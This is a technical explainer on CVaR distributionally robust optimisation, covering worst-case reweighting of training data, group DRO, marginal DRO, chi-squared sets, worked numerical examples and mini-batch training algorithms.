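# CVaR-DRO: training a model on the worst-case part of its data

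## Average-loss training and the idea of a worst-case distribution

Conditional value at risk distributionally robust optimisation (CVaR-DRO) trains a machine-learning model to do well on the hardest part of its data. Standard training minimises the average error over all the training examples, whereas CVaR-DRO minimises the average over only the worst fraction of them, such as the worst tenth. The examples in that fraction change as the model changes. The method combines conditional value at risk, a measure of risk from finance, with distributionally robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst probability distribution in a set. Machine-learning researchers adopted it because models with excellent average scores often fail on particular kinds of people, images or sentences, and the data often has no labels identifying them.

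### Average loss and what it can hide

A model with adjustable parameters θ makes a prediction for each example z, such as an image with its label. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) scores the prediction, and a higher score means a worse prediction. The usual loss for classifiers is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

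The examples come from a training distribution P, which fixes how often each kind of example turns up. Nobody has P itself, only n examples drawn from it, so the standard procedure minimises the average over those:

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

This is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM ("risk" here just means expected loss). Every example carries the same weight, 1/n.

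Now suppose that 950 of 1,000 training examples belong to a majority and 50 to a minority, and that training has to settle on one of two models:

| | Average loss, majority | Average loss, minority | Average loss, all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.195 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.210 |

ERM selects model A, even though its loss on the minority is five times model B's. The minority makes up 5% of the data, so a large improvement there lowers the average loss less than a small improvement on the majority.

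Which model has the lower average loss also depends on the minority's share of the data. Model B's average is lower once that share passes about 6%, and at 20% it is 0.24, against 0.48 for model A. So a developer who cares only about the average can still regret choosing model A if the model's users are distributed differently from the people in the training set.

This happens in practice. *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Duchi and Namkoong, 2018) cites speech recognisers that are inaccurate for people with minority accents, and face recognition, video captioning and language identification systems whose performance varies with race, gender or age.

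### Groups and spurious correlations

A *subpopulation* is any part of the data distribution, whether or not anyone has labelled it. A *group* is a subpopulation that someone has defined in advance. Unlike some training methods, CVaR-DRO does not need to know the group of every training example.

The standard example of a group that ERM might neglect comes from an image task called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The model has to tell waterbirds (seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. The backgrounds are either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

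Bird type and background together give four groups. They are very unequal: of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

The link between the image background and the label is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds in most of the training data but not in some groups. A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95% of the training images but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Its *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group it handles worst, would be zero.

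Sagawa and colleagues split each bird type evenly between the two backgrounds in the validation and test images so that they could measure the rare groups reliably. They weight the groups by their training proportions when they report average test accuracy, so "average accuracy" on Waterbirds describes the skewed training mix rather than the balanced test set.

The same structure also occurs in data that, unlike the pasted birds, nobody arranged on purpose. In another task from Sagawa and colleagues, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The crowdworkers who wrote the contradicting sentences used words like "never" and "nobody" unusually often. A model can do well on average by treating negation as a sign of contradiction, but it will then fail on contradictions without such words.

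### Minimising over models, maximising over distributions

If the mix of examples at deployment is uncertain, one response is to write down a set of mixes that seem possible and choose the model whose loss is lowest under the worst of them. This is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). With 𝒬 for the set of distributions under consideration, the problem is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

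The inner maximisation takes the current model as given and finds the distribution on which it does worst. The outer minimisation adjusts the model to lower that worst value. (Strictly the inner "max" should be a supremum, as some sets only approach their worst case without containing it.)

In the example above, suppose 𝒬 contains every mix with a minority share between 5% and 20%. Both models do worst at 20%, where model B has the lower average loss.

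*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. It places DRO between stochastic programming and robust optimisation. Stochastic programming, which began in 1955 and underlies ERM, assumes a single known distribution and minimises the expected loss. Robust optimisation, which dates from the 1970s, uses no probabilities and guards against the worst outcome in a set, which can make it too cautious to be useful. DRO minimises the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set.

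What DRO does depends on which distributions are in 𝒬. This report calls 𝒬 the *candidate set*, and the literature calls it the uncertainty set or ambiguity set. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. If it contains every possible weighting of the training examples, the worst case puts all its weight on the example with the highest loss, so training minimizes the largest loss on any single example.

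For any distribution in the set, the model's expected loss cannot exceed the worst-case value that training minimised. This guarantee does not cover distributions outside the set. Even within the set it is only an upper bound, and Duchi and Namkoong point out that the formulation does not guarantee that the robust model will beat the ERM model on a shift milder than the worst one. A larger set covers more distributions, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that a very general one can yield pessimistic models, tuned to worst cases too implausible to matter.

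Researchers have built candidate sets in several ways. Scarf's approach, fixing a few moments such as the mean and variance, has the drawback that wildly different distributions can share the same moments, so the set always includes some that ample data would rule out. The sets that matter most for comparison with CVaR-DRO are these:

- Sets from labelled groups contain every mixture of the groups, so the proportions can change but the make-up of each group cannot.
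- Sets from reweighted examples keep the training examples as they are and change how much each one counts, within some limit.
- Wasserstein sets let the data points themselves move, and limit how far they move in total.

The labelled-group version is *group DRO*. The average loss under a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so it can never exceed the largest of them. The search over mixtures therefore collapses to a search over groups. Writing $P_g$ for the distribution of examples within group g, the problem becomes

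$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

In the two-model example, this compares 2.00 with 0.40, and the size of the minority no longer affects the comparison. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, but not for the examples the model is used on after training. Someone must also identify the right groups beforehand. This is easy for Waterbirds because the people who defined the groups also added the backgrounds to the images.

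CVaR-DRO belongs to the reweighting family. Reweighting needs no group labels because it can raise the weight of any collection of examples, whether or not the collection has a name. However, it cannot create new examples. The 56 waterbirds on land can come to dominate the reweighted training set, but if there had been none, reweighting could not have added any. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) lists a version of this limit among the known shortcomings of φ-divergence sets, the best-known reweighting sets, which cap a measure of how unevenly the weights may change. Around a finite data set, these sets contain no continuous distribution.

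Wasserstein sets avoid that limit because they can include points that were never in the data. But Duchi and Namkoong note that tractable versions exist only under restrictive conditions, whereas their own reweighting problems can be solved efficiently at large scale. Both families remain in use, and *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) still treats them as the canonical examples.

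### Where CVaR came from

Conditional value at risk began as a fix for value at risk (VaR), an older measure that banks used. VaR at the 90% level is the amount that losses will not exceed in 90% of cases, but it doesn't measure how large they can be in the other 10%.

*Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (Royset, 2022) illustrates why this matters with a simulation of 50 years of earthquake damage around Vancouver. The VaR at 90% is 4.39 billion Canadian dollars, which suggests a fairly resilient region. But the CVaR, the average over the worst tenth of the simulated outcomes, is 28.92 billion, and the largest outcome is 373 billion.

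VaR's second defect is that it can penalise diversification. Royset considers two independent investments, each of which loses two dollars per dollar invested with probability 0.1 and otherwise gains one. If a million dollars goes into one of them, the VaR at 90% is a gain of a million. If the money is split equally between the two, the VaR becomes a loss of half a million, even though the chance of losing the full two million drops from 10% to 1%. CVaR sensibly ranks the split as less risky, with a value of 0.65 million dollars compared with 2 million for the single investment.

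Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues turned this sort of complaint into axioms in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999). They called a risk measure *coherent* if it has four properties. One of these, which CVaR has and VaR lacks, is that the risk of two positions combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

As Kuhn and colleagues recount, a coherent risk measure that meets one further technical condition always equals the worst-case expected loss over some set of distributions. Minimising such a measure is therefore the same as solving a DRO problem.

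For CVaR, the set contains all reweightings that keep each outcome's probability below a fixed multiple of its original value. Royset illustrates the equivalence with two characters who always arrive at the same number. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, so he judges a decision by its tail average. Ms. Ambiguous doesn't particularly dislike risk but distrusts the probabilities, so she computes an ordinary expectation under the worst reweighting in the set.

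CVaR became practical when Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000), in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, showed how to minimise a portfolio's CVaR without first working out where the tail begins. Their method finds the portfolio and the start of the tail together. For portfolios, this is often a linear programming problem, which solvers could already handle quickly. They remarked that the technique should also work outside finance.

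Royset lists later uses of CVaR in inventory control, energy and engineering design, and then in machine learning, including computer vision, fairness, and training across many devices that each keep their own data. In Duchi and Namkoong's interpretation, which matters most here, the outcomes are examples and the loss is a model's loss on them. CVaR is then the expected loss on the worst subpopulation that makes up at least a given share of the data. Minimising it protects every subpopulation of at least that size, including those nobody has labelled.

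### The meaning of α

That share is the *tail fraction* α, a number between 0 and 1. CVaR at level α is the average loss over the worst α-fraction of the data. At α = 1, the tail is the whole data set, so CVaR-DRO is the same as ERM. Smaller values give more robustness, in that they guard against high loss on smaller subpopulations.

Papers differ on this, and the clash is easy to miss because the same letter can mean opposite things. Royset uses α for the part of the distribution *outside* the tail, so a larger α there means more robustness. Rockafellar and Uryasev call that number β and use α for something else again, the loss at which the tail begins (η here). The tail-fraction convention is common in machine learning. A recent example is Londschien (2026), in *CVaR anchor regression protects against rare shifts*, which applies CVaR to whole environments, such as hospitals or regions,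 in place of single examples. The worst 5% looks like this in each:

| Source | Level for the worst 5% | Symbol for the loss where the tail begins |
|---|---|---|
| Duchi and Namkoong | α = 0.05 | η |
| Londschien | α = 0.05 | t |
| Royset | α = 0.95 | γ |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | β = 0.95 | α |

The name varies as well. Expected shortfall, average value at risk, tail value at risk and superquantile are all now synonyms for CVaR.

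## The candidate distributions and how the worst one is found

The candidate set of CVaR-DRO contains every distribution that gives each example at most 1/α times its original weight. At α = 0.25, an example can count up to four times as much as in ordinary training, or not at all. For a fixed model, finding the worst distribution in this set takes little more than sorting the losses.

### Three descriptions of the same set

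Write P for the training distribution and Q for a candidate. Three conditions on Q turn out to be equivalent:

- Q is a component of the training mixture: P = βQ + (1 − β)Q′ for some share β of at least α and some other distribution Q′.
- The density ratio dQ/dP, which measures how much more likely each example is under Q than under P, never exceeds 1/α.
- If P consists of n equally weighted examples, Q gives each of them a weight between 0 and 1/(αn), and the weights add up to 1.

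The mixture condition connects the set to subpopulations. If a group of people makes up a share β of the data, then P is a mixture of that group's distribution (Q) and everyone else's (Q′). The images that the model gets wrong can also be Q, if there are enough of them.

To see why the conditions agree, suppose first that Q is a mixture component. For any collection of examples A,

$$P(A) = \beta\, Q(A) + (1-\beta)\, Q'(A) \;\ge\; \beta\, Q(A),$$

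because probabilities are never negative. So Q(A) is at most P(A)/β, which is at most P(A)/α. This is the limit on the density ratio.

Going the other way, start with a Q whose density ratio never exceeds 1/α. Take a portion of size α with the distribution Q out of P, and rescale what is left:

$$Q' = \frac{P - \alpha Q}{1-\alpha}$$

The limit on the ratio means that αQ(A) never exceeds P(A), so Q′ has no negative probabilities. Its total probability is 1, so Q is a component of the mixture P = αQ + (1 − α)Q′. (At α = 1 the limit forces Q to equal P.) Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) use this construction in their proof in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*. The condition on example weights is the density-ratio condition for a finite data set. Each example has probability 1/n under P, so a weight of q gives a ratio of nq, and nq ≤ 1/α gives q ≤ 1/(αn).

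When αn is a whole number k, the candidate set consists of the distributions that put weight 1/k on each of k examples, and all mixtures of these distributions. Chen, Shi and Soh (2026) prove this in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*. A mixture's loss can't exceed the largest loss among its parts, so at least one of the equal-weight distributions is always among the worst candidates.

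CVaR-DRO compares the equal-weight distributions on every set of k examples. If every group has k members, group DRO compares only the ones that match a named group. With 1,000 examples and α = 0.05, there are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to choose the 50 examples.

### Finding the worst weights by sorting

Nobody has to go through those 10⁸⁴ subsets one by one. Fix the model, and let ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ be its losses on the n training examples. The inner search is then the problem

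$$\max_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i \ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i = 1$$

and the following procedure solves it exactly:

1. Sort the examples from the highest loss to the lowest.
2. Give the first example the maximum weight, 1/(αn), then the second, and continue down the list.
3. When less than the maximum is left, give all of it to the next example. The rest get zero.

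No other weights give a higher weighted loss. If an example has less than its maximum weight while one with a lower loss has some weight, moving weight to the example with the higher loss raises the total. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025) point out in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this is the greedy solution to a knapsack problem with divisible items.

Levy, Carmon and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write the resulting value in closed form. With ℓ₍₁₎ for the highest loss, ℓ₍₂₎ for the next, and k for αn rounded down,

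$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell_{(i)} + \Big(1 - \frac{k}{\alpha n}\Big)\,\ell_{(k+1)}$$

The second term is the leftover weight, which is zero when αn is a whole number. If αn is 1 or less, a single example can take all the weight, so CVaR is the largest loss.

For example, suppose that a model has losses of 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on ten examples. The average is 1.2. At α = 0.25, the tail contains αn = 2.5 examples and the maximum weight is 1/2.5 = 0.4:

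| Loss | Weight in ERM | Worst-case weight | Contribution to CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The other seven | 0.1 each | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3.2 |

Half of the third example's probability falls in the tail, so it gets half the maximum weight. The CVaR is 3.2, nearly three times the average loss.

The order of the losses can change after every training step, and the worst-case weights can change with it. These weights are therefore not the same as the least favourable mixture, which is a single distribution on which average-loss training would give the DRO solution. Sorting every loss before every step takes a lot of computation on large data sets, so practical algorithms sort small random batches.

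### The dual formula and the threshold η

CVaR also has a formula that replaces the n weights with a single number η. Write (u)₊ for u if u is positive and 0 otherwise, so that (ℓᵢ − η)₊ is the amount by which a loss exceeds η. For any η at all, and any weights in the candidate set,

$$\sum_i q_i \ell_i \;=\; \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta) \;\le\; \eta + \sum_i q_i(\ell_i - \eta)_+ \;\le\; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i (\ell_i - \eta)_+$$

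The equality holds because the weights add up to 1. The first inequality replaces negative differences with zero, and the second raises every weight to its maximum. So the right-hand side is an upper bound on the worst case for any η.

One choice of η makes the bound exact. Both inequalities become equalities if examples with losses below η have no weight and examples with losses above η have the maximum weight. The sorted weights have this property when η is the loss of the last example to receive any weight. Hence the lowest upper bound is the worst case itself:

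$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[(\ell(\theta; z) - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

Optimisation theory calls this the *dual* of the inner search.

In the ten-loss example, the last example to receive weight has a loss of 2. At η = 2, only two losses exceed the threshold, by 2 and by 1, so the average excess over all ten losses is 0.3. Dividing by 0.25 gives 1.2, and adding η gives 3.2, the same as before. Other thresholds give higher values. For example, η = 1 and η = 3 both give 3.4.

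Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and lowers the second by that amount times the share of examples whose loss is above η, divided by α. The two changes cancel when that share equals α, so the optimal η is where the tail starts. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, give it as the (1 − α)-quantile of the losses. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, call the same number the α-quantile because they count down from the largest loss.

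The threshold η isn't always unique. At α = 0.2, the tail is exactly the two examples with losses of 4 and 3, and any η from 2 to 3 gives the correct CVaR of 3.5.

The dual matters for training because it removes the inner maximisation. Minimising CVaR over the model becomes

$$\min_{\theta,\, \eta} \; \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(\ell(\theta; z_i) - \eta\big)_+$$

which, as Levy and colleagues observe, is an ordinary ERM problem with one extra parameter. If the loss is convex in θ (as it is for logistic regression, but not for neural networks), the whole problem is convex in θ and η together. Rockafellar and Uryasev's method for portfolios relies on the same formula.

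### When only whole groups can change weight

So far, the search could weight each example separately. It can instead be restricted to reweighting whole groups, with equal weights for the examples within each group. A group with share p of the data can then have a weight of at most p/α. Gotoh and colleagues prove the sorting solution for outcomes with unequal probabilities, so it also works when each outcome is a group and its loss is the group's average loss.

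Sort the ten examples into three groups. Group C contains only the example with loss 3.0, group B contains the losses 4.0 and 0.1, and group A has the other seven. At α = 0.25:

| Group | Share of data | Average loss | Maximum weight | Worst-case weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.1 | 3.00 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 2.05 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.70 | 2.8 | 0 |

The group-level CVaR is 0.4 × 3.00 + 0.6 × 2.05 = 2.43. This is lower than the example-level value of 3.2 because putting weight on group B's loss of 4.0 now also puts weight on its loss of 0.1. In general, the group-level value never exceeds the example-level one, because any group weights within the group limits also keep each example's weight within its limit.

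Group DRO gives 3.0 here, which is the loss of group C. The group-level CVaR is lower because group C is too small to receive all the weight. If α were 0.1 or less, C could receive all of it, and the two methods would give the same value. Group-level CVaR is therefore a compromise between ERM and group DRO that prevents very small groups from dominating.

### What example-level CVaR guarantees for groups

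The protection that CVaR-DRO gives to every sufficiently large group, labelled or not, has a one-line proof. With $P_g$ again for the distribution of examples in group g, and $p_g$ for the group's share of the data,

$$P = p_g P_g + (1 - p_g) P_{\text{rest}}$$

where $P_{\text{rest}}$ is the distribution of the other examples. If $p_g$ is at least α, this is the mixture condition with β = $p_g$, so $P_g$ is in the candidate set. The model's average loss on the group therefore cannot exceed the worst case over the set, which is CVaR at level α.

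The argument applies to each group separately, so the groups can overlap. A single CVaR value bounds the loss for women, people over 60, and women over 60, as long as each group makes up at least a share α of the data. Zhai and colleagues state the result with α equal to the share of the smallest group. The bound applies to the distribution used to compute CVaR, so a low CVaR on the training examples does not by itself guarantee a low loss on new examples from the group.

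The condition on size is necessary. At α = 0.5, the example-level CVaR of the ten losses is 2.1, the average of the five largest. Group C has only a tenth of the data, and its loss of 3.0 exceeds that CVaR.

For groups that are large enough, the bound holds but can be very loose. A group's loss is an average over its easy and hard examples, whereas the tail contains the hardest examples from all groups. At α = 0.2, CVaR is 3.5, but the two groups that meet the size condition have losses of only 2.05 and 0.70. In a more extreme case, a classifier makes errors on 10% of every group, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer. At α = 0.1, the tail consists entirely of errors, so CVaR is 1, ten times the loss of any group.

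Because the bound is loose, lowering CVaR does not always help the worst group. Suppose a second model has a loss of 3.0 on both of group B's examples and less than 3.0 on everything else. Its CVaR at α = 0.2 is 3.0, an improvement on 3.5, but group B's average loss has risen from 2.05 to 3.0.

In Waterbirds, the rarest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. For the candidate distributions to include one made up only of this group, α must be no more than about 1.2%, which lets the search multiply an image's weight by up to 86. The tail then holds 56 images, which can come from any of the four groups. CVaR equals the rarest group's loss only if that group's images have the 56 highest losses.

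### Reweighting inputs but not labels

Li and colleagues tighten the bound by first averaging out some of the variation between examples. They average the model's loss over all examples that share the same value of a chosen set of attributes, Z, and then take the CVaR of those averages. If Z is the entire example, including its label, the result is example-level CVaR, which is 3.2 for the ten losses. If Z is the group, the result is group-level CVaR, which is 2.43. If Z is the same for everyone, the result is the overall average, 1.2.

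Li and colleagues use this to test finished models. In one example, a model predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, and its error varies far more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. To cover patients of every race aged 50 or older, they set α to the share of the smallest such group, 5%. They also solve for the smallest α at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable. If the highest acceptable loss in the ten-loss example were 2.1, that α would be 0.5 at the example level.

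Duchi and colleagues choose Z to be the input, and train models on the resulting objective. An example is now a pair (X, Y) of an input and a label. The search can change how often each input X occurs, but the distribution of labels for a given input stays fixed. What matters for each input is then its *conditional risk*, the average loss over the labels that it might have:

$$r_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\theta; (X, Y)) \mid X = x\big]$$

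The worst case is the CVaR of this quantity, with the same dual as before:

$$\max_{Q_X} \; \mathbb{E}_{X \sim Q_X}[r_\theta(X)] = \min_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P_X}\big[(r_\theta(X) - \eta)_+\big] \Big\}$$

Duchi and colleagues call this *marginal DRO* and the example-level method *joint DRO*. The value of marginal DRO is never higher than example-level CVaR, and the two are equal if the input fully determines the label.

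The difference matters when labels are noisy. Suppose thirteen people rate how similar two words are, and their ratings vary, so no prediction can match them all. The example-level search can put its weight on only the ratings furthest from the prediction, which treats ordinary disagreement as a subpopulation on which the model does badly. The marginal search can only raise or lower the weight of all the word pair's ratings together.

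Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a small regression problem, where the model is a straight line through the origin with slope θ and the loss is the absolute error. In the majority, 85% of the data, X lies between 0 and 1, and Y equals X plus standard normal noise. In the minority, X lies between −1 and 0, and Y equals −X exactly. The best slope would be 1 for the majority alone and −1 for the minority alone.

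ERM gives a slope of 1, with an average loss of about 0.80 for the majority and 1.0 for the minority. Duchi and colleagues favour a line that is nearly flat. At a slope of exactly 0, the minority's loss falls to 0.5 and the majority's rises only to about 0.92.

Example-level CVaR-DRO doesn't find this compromise. With the ERM line, about three quarters of the worst 15% of examples are majority points with a lot of noise, which moving the line cannot remove. The inputs with the highest conditional risk, however, are mostly in the minority. In the experiment, only marginal DRO produced a line that fitted both groups.

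#### Estimating the conditional risk

Most data sets contain only one label for each input, so the conditional risk that marginal DRO relies on cannot be observed directly. If several annotators label each input, averaging the losses on their labels gives an estimate. Otherwise, Duchi and colleagues assume that the conditional risk changes gradually between similar inputs. Their method smooths the losses by shifting loss between examples, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the inputs, and then counts only the loss that remains above η.

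A smoothness setting L controls how much neighbouring inputs can differ. At L = 0 the method reduces to ERM, and as L grows without limit it becomes joint DRO.

The theoretical guarantee weakens quickly as the number of input dimensions grows. For the version used in most of the experiments, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the bound takes 2,048 times as much data. In simulations, the method did much better than the bound guarantees. With 50 dimensions, it beat both ERM and joint DRO once there were more than 1,000 examples.

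The computation is harder to avoid. Li and colleagues note that each training step requires solving a convex problem with n² variables, and that the approach does not scale to deep networks, which can overfit the training data. This is partly why they use the approach to test models instead of training them.

#### Results on real data

Duchi and colleagues compared the three methods on several small tasks, using linear or quadratic models. Their marginal DRO penalises the squared excess over η, a somewhat more cautious objective than plain CVaR.

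The word-similarity experiment used 1,989 individual ratings for training, with α = 0.3. All the methods had low average error, but ERM's predictions were close to random on the worst 5% or so of the test set. Joint DRO, which searches at the level of individual examples, cut the error there by nearly half despite the noisy labels, and marginal DRO cut it further.

Plain CVaR-DRO did not help predict whether convicted people would reoffend in the COMPAS data set. For each of seven attributes, such as being female or being Black, Duchi and colleagues split the test data into two groups and recorded the higher of the two error rates, averaged over 100 random divisions into training and test data. ERM's error rates ranged from 37.5% to 44.6%. Plain CVaR-DRO's were higher on all seven attributes, by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points. Marginal DRO, with the better of two smoothness settings, had slightly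 lower error rates than ERM on six of the seven, by 1.1 to 2.6 points.

In a third experiment, models trained on red wines predicted the quality of white wines. The theory doesn't cover this case, because white wines are not a subpopulation of the training data. Marginal DRO had lower losses than both alternatives, on all the white wines and on their worst subsets.

Using the narrower set means assuming that people with the same recorded input have the same distribution of labels, whichever subpopulation they belong to. Duchi and colleagues say this assumption probably fails for reoffending, because unrecorded factors such as income affect the outcome and also vary with race. They extend the method with a limit δ on how much such hidden factors can change the conditional risk. At δ = 0 the method is marginal DRO, and as δ grows it turns back into joint DRO. The cautious example-level set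 is therefore appropriate if hidden factors could have a large effect.

### Chi-squared sets

The most common alternative to CVaR in the reweighting family is the *chi-squared set*. It limits the average squared change in the weights, where CVaR limits the largest weight. For n examples, the set contains all weights with

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n q_i - 1)^2 \le \rho$$

where a larger radius ρ allows more reweighting. Duchi and Namkoong place both sets in one family of divergences with a power k, in which chi-squared has k = 2 and CVaR is the limit as k goes to infinity.

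The worst-case weights have a different shape. In CVaR, every example above the threshold has the same weight. In a chi-squared set, as Levy and colleagues show, an example's weight is proportional to the amount by which its loss exceeds the threshold:

$$q_i \propto (\ell_i - \eta)_+$$

A single very high loss can therefore receive more of the total weight. The chi-squared set contains every CVaR candidate if ρ is at least ½(1/α − 1), which is 1.5 at α = 0.25. With that radius, the three highest of the ten losses have weights of about 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15, compared with 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 for CVaR, and the worst-case loss is 3.37 instead of 3.2.

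A chi-squared set that contains all the CVaR candidates also inherits the bound on group losses, but the bound is looser. Zhai and colleagues prove the ordering

$$\text{worst group's loss} \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha \;\le\; \text{chi-squared worst case}$$

for α equal to the smallest group's share and a radius of ½(1/α − 1)². At α = 0.25 this radius is 4.5. For only ten examples, that is enough to put all the weight on one of them, so the worst-case loss is the maximum, 4.0.

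The two sets also differ when they allow only a little reweighting. Gotoh and colleagues show that the worst case over a small chi-squared set is approximately the average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell] + \sqrt{2\rho\,\text{Var}(\ell)}$$

This penalises variation anywhere in the losses. For CVaR with α close to 1, the amount added to the average depends only on the gap between the average and the lowest loss. At α = 0.95, the ten-loss CVaR is 1.258. The nine highest losses each gain about 5% in weight, and the example with a loss of 0.1 loses almost half its weight. With α this close to 1, CVaR-DRO discounts the easiest examples and treats all the others alike. It concentrates on the hardest examples only when α is much smaller.

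## Algorithms that run the search during training

Machine-learning models usually learn by gradient descent, which changes the parameters θ in many small steps. The gradient is the direction in which the training objective rises fastest, and each step goes the opposite way. For ERM, the gradient is the plain average of the gradients of the individual losses. For CVaR-DRO, it is their average under the worst-case weights q*, which come from sorting the losses:

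$$\nabla\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i^{*}\, \nabla \ell(\theta; z_i)$$

The weights can stay fixed in this calculation because they change only when two losses swap places at the threshold, and the two losses are equal at that moment.

An exact step needs the current loss of every training example, and the step makes all those losses out of date. ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, has about 1.2 million training images, so each exact step takes about 1.2 million loss evaluations. ERM avoids this computation with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of perhaps 500 examples. The estimate is right on average because each example contributes to the ERM gradient independently of the others. In CVaR, however, whether an example counts depends on the other examples' losses as well as its own.

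### Averaging the worst part of each batch

The simplest remedy is to run the search inside each batch. With a batch of m examples and a step size γ, the algorithm is:

```
start with parameters θ
repeat:
    draw m training examples at random
    compute their losses under θ
    sort them from the highest loss to the lowest
    k ← αm, rounded down
    give each of the first k examples the weight 1/(αm)
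    give the next example the leftover weight, 1 − k/(αm)
    give the rest the weight 0
    g ← weighted sum of the examples' gradients
    θ ← θ − γ g
```

At α = 0.1, the model trains on the ten examples with the highest loss in each batch of 100. Levy and colleagues note that Kawaguchi and Lu had already proposed essentially the same algorithm, without connecting it to CVaR.

This estimate of CVaR is too low on average. Take the ten losses from the previous section (4, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1) with α = 0.5, where the true CVaR is 2.1. Now draw batches of two distinct examples. The tail of each batch is one example, so the estimate is the larger of the two losses. There are 45 possible pairs. The loss of 4 is the larger one in nine of them, the loss of 3 in eight, and so on, which makes the expected estimate

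$$\frac{9(4) + 8(3) + 7(2) + 6(1) + 5(0.5) + 4(0.5) + 3(0.4) + 2(0.3) + 1(0.2)}{45} \approx 1.92$$

The expected estimate is about 2.04 with batches of four. With a batch of one, the only example is the whole tail, so every example counts equally. The expected estimate is then the plain average, 1.2, and the method is the same as ERM.

The shortfall comes from easy batches. If a batch contains the losses 0.2 and 0.1, the algorithm trains on the example with loss 0.2, which is far below the losses in the worst half of the data. Averaged over all the pairs, the weights on the ten examples fall gradually from 0.2 to 0, whereas the exact search gives 0.2 to each of the five examples with the highest losses and nothing to the others. None of the averaged weights exceeds the limit of 1/(αn) = 0.2, so they are one of the candidate distributions, and their weighted loss can't exceed that of the worst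 candidate. The same argument works for any model and batch size, so the bias is never upward.

Levy and colleagues bound its size. If losses lie between 0 and B, then up to a constant factor

$$0 \;\le\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha - \text{expected batch estimate} \;\lesssim\; \frac{B}{\sqrt{\alpha m}}$$

The bound on the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√(αm), where αm is the number of tail examples in a batch, so halving the bound takes a batch four times as large. No better bound holds in general, because losses that take only two values can have a bias of this order. But if the losses have no large gap near the threshold, the bias shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/m. The variance of the gradient estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/(αm).

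### Correcting the bias with occasional large batches

A large batch on every step would make the bias small but would lose most of the savings. Levy and colleagues also analyse a *multilevel Monte Carlo* estimator, adapted from earlier work by Blanchet and Glynn, which uses a large batch only now and then:

1. Pick a number of doublings J at random: 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to a fixed limit, which takes the remaining probability.
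2. Draw a small batch of m₀ examples and enlarge it to 2ᴶm₀.
3. Compute the mini-batch CVaR gradient on the first m₀ examples.
4. Compute it again on the whole enlarged batch and on each of its halves, and subtract the average of the two halves from the whole.
5. Divide this difference by the probability of having picked J, and add it to the gradient from the third step.

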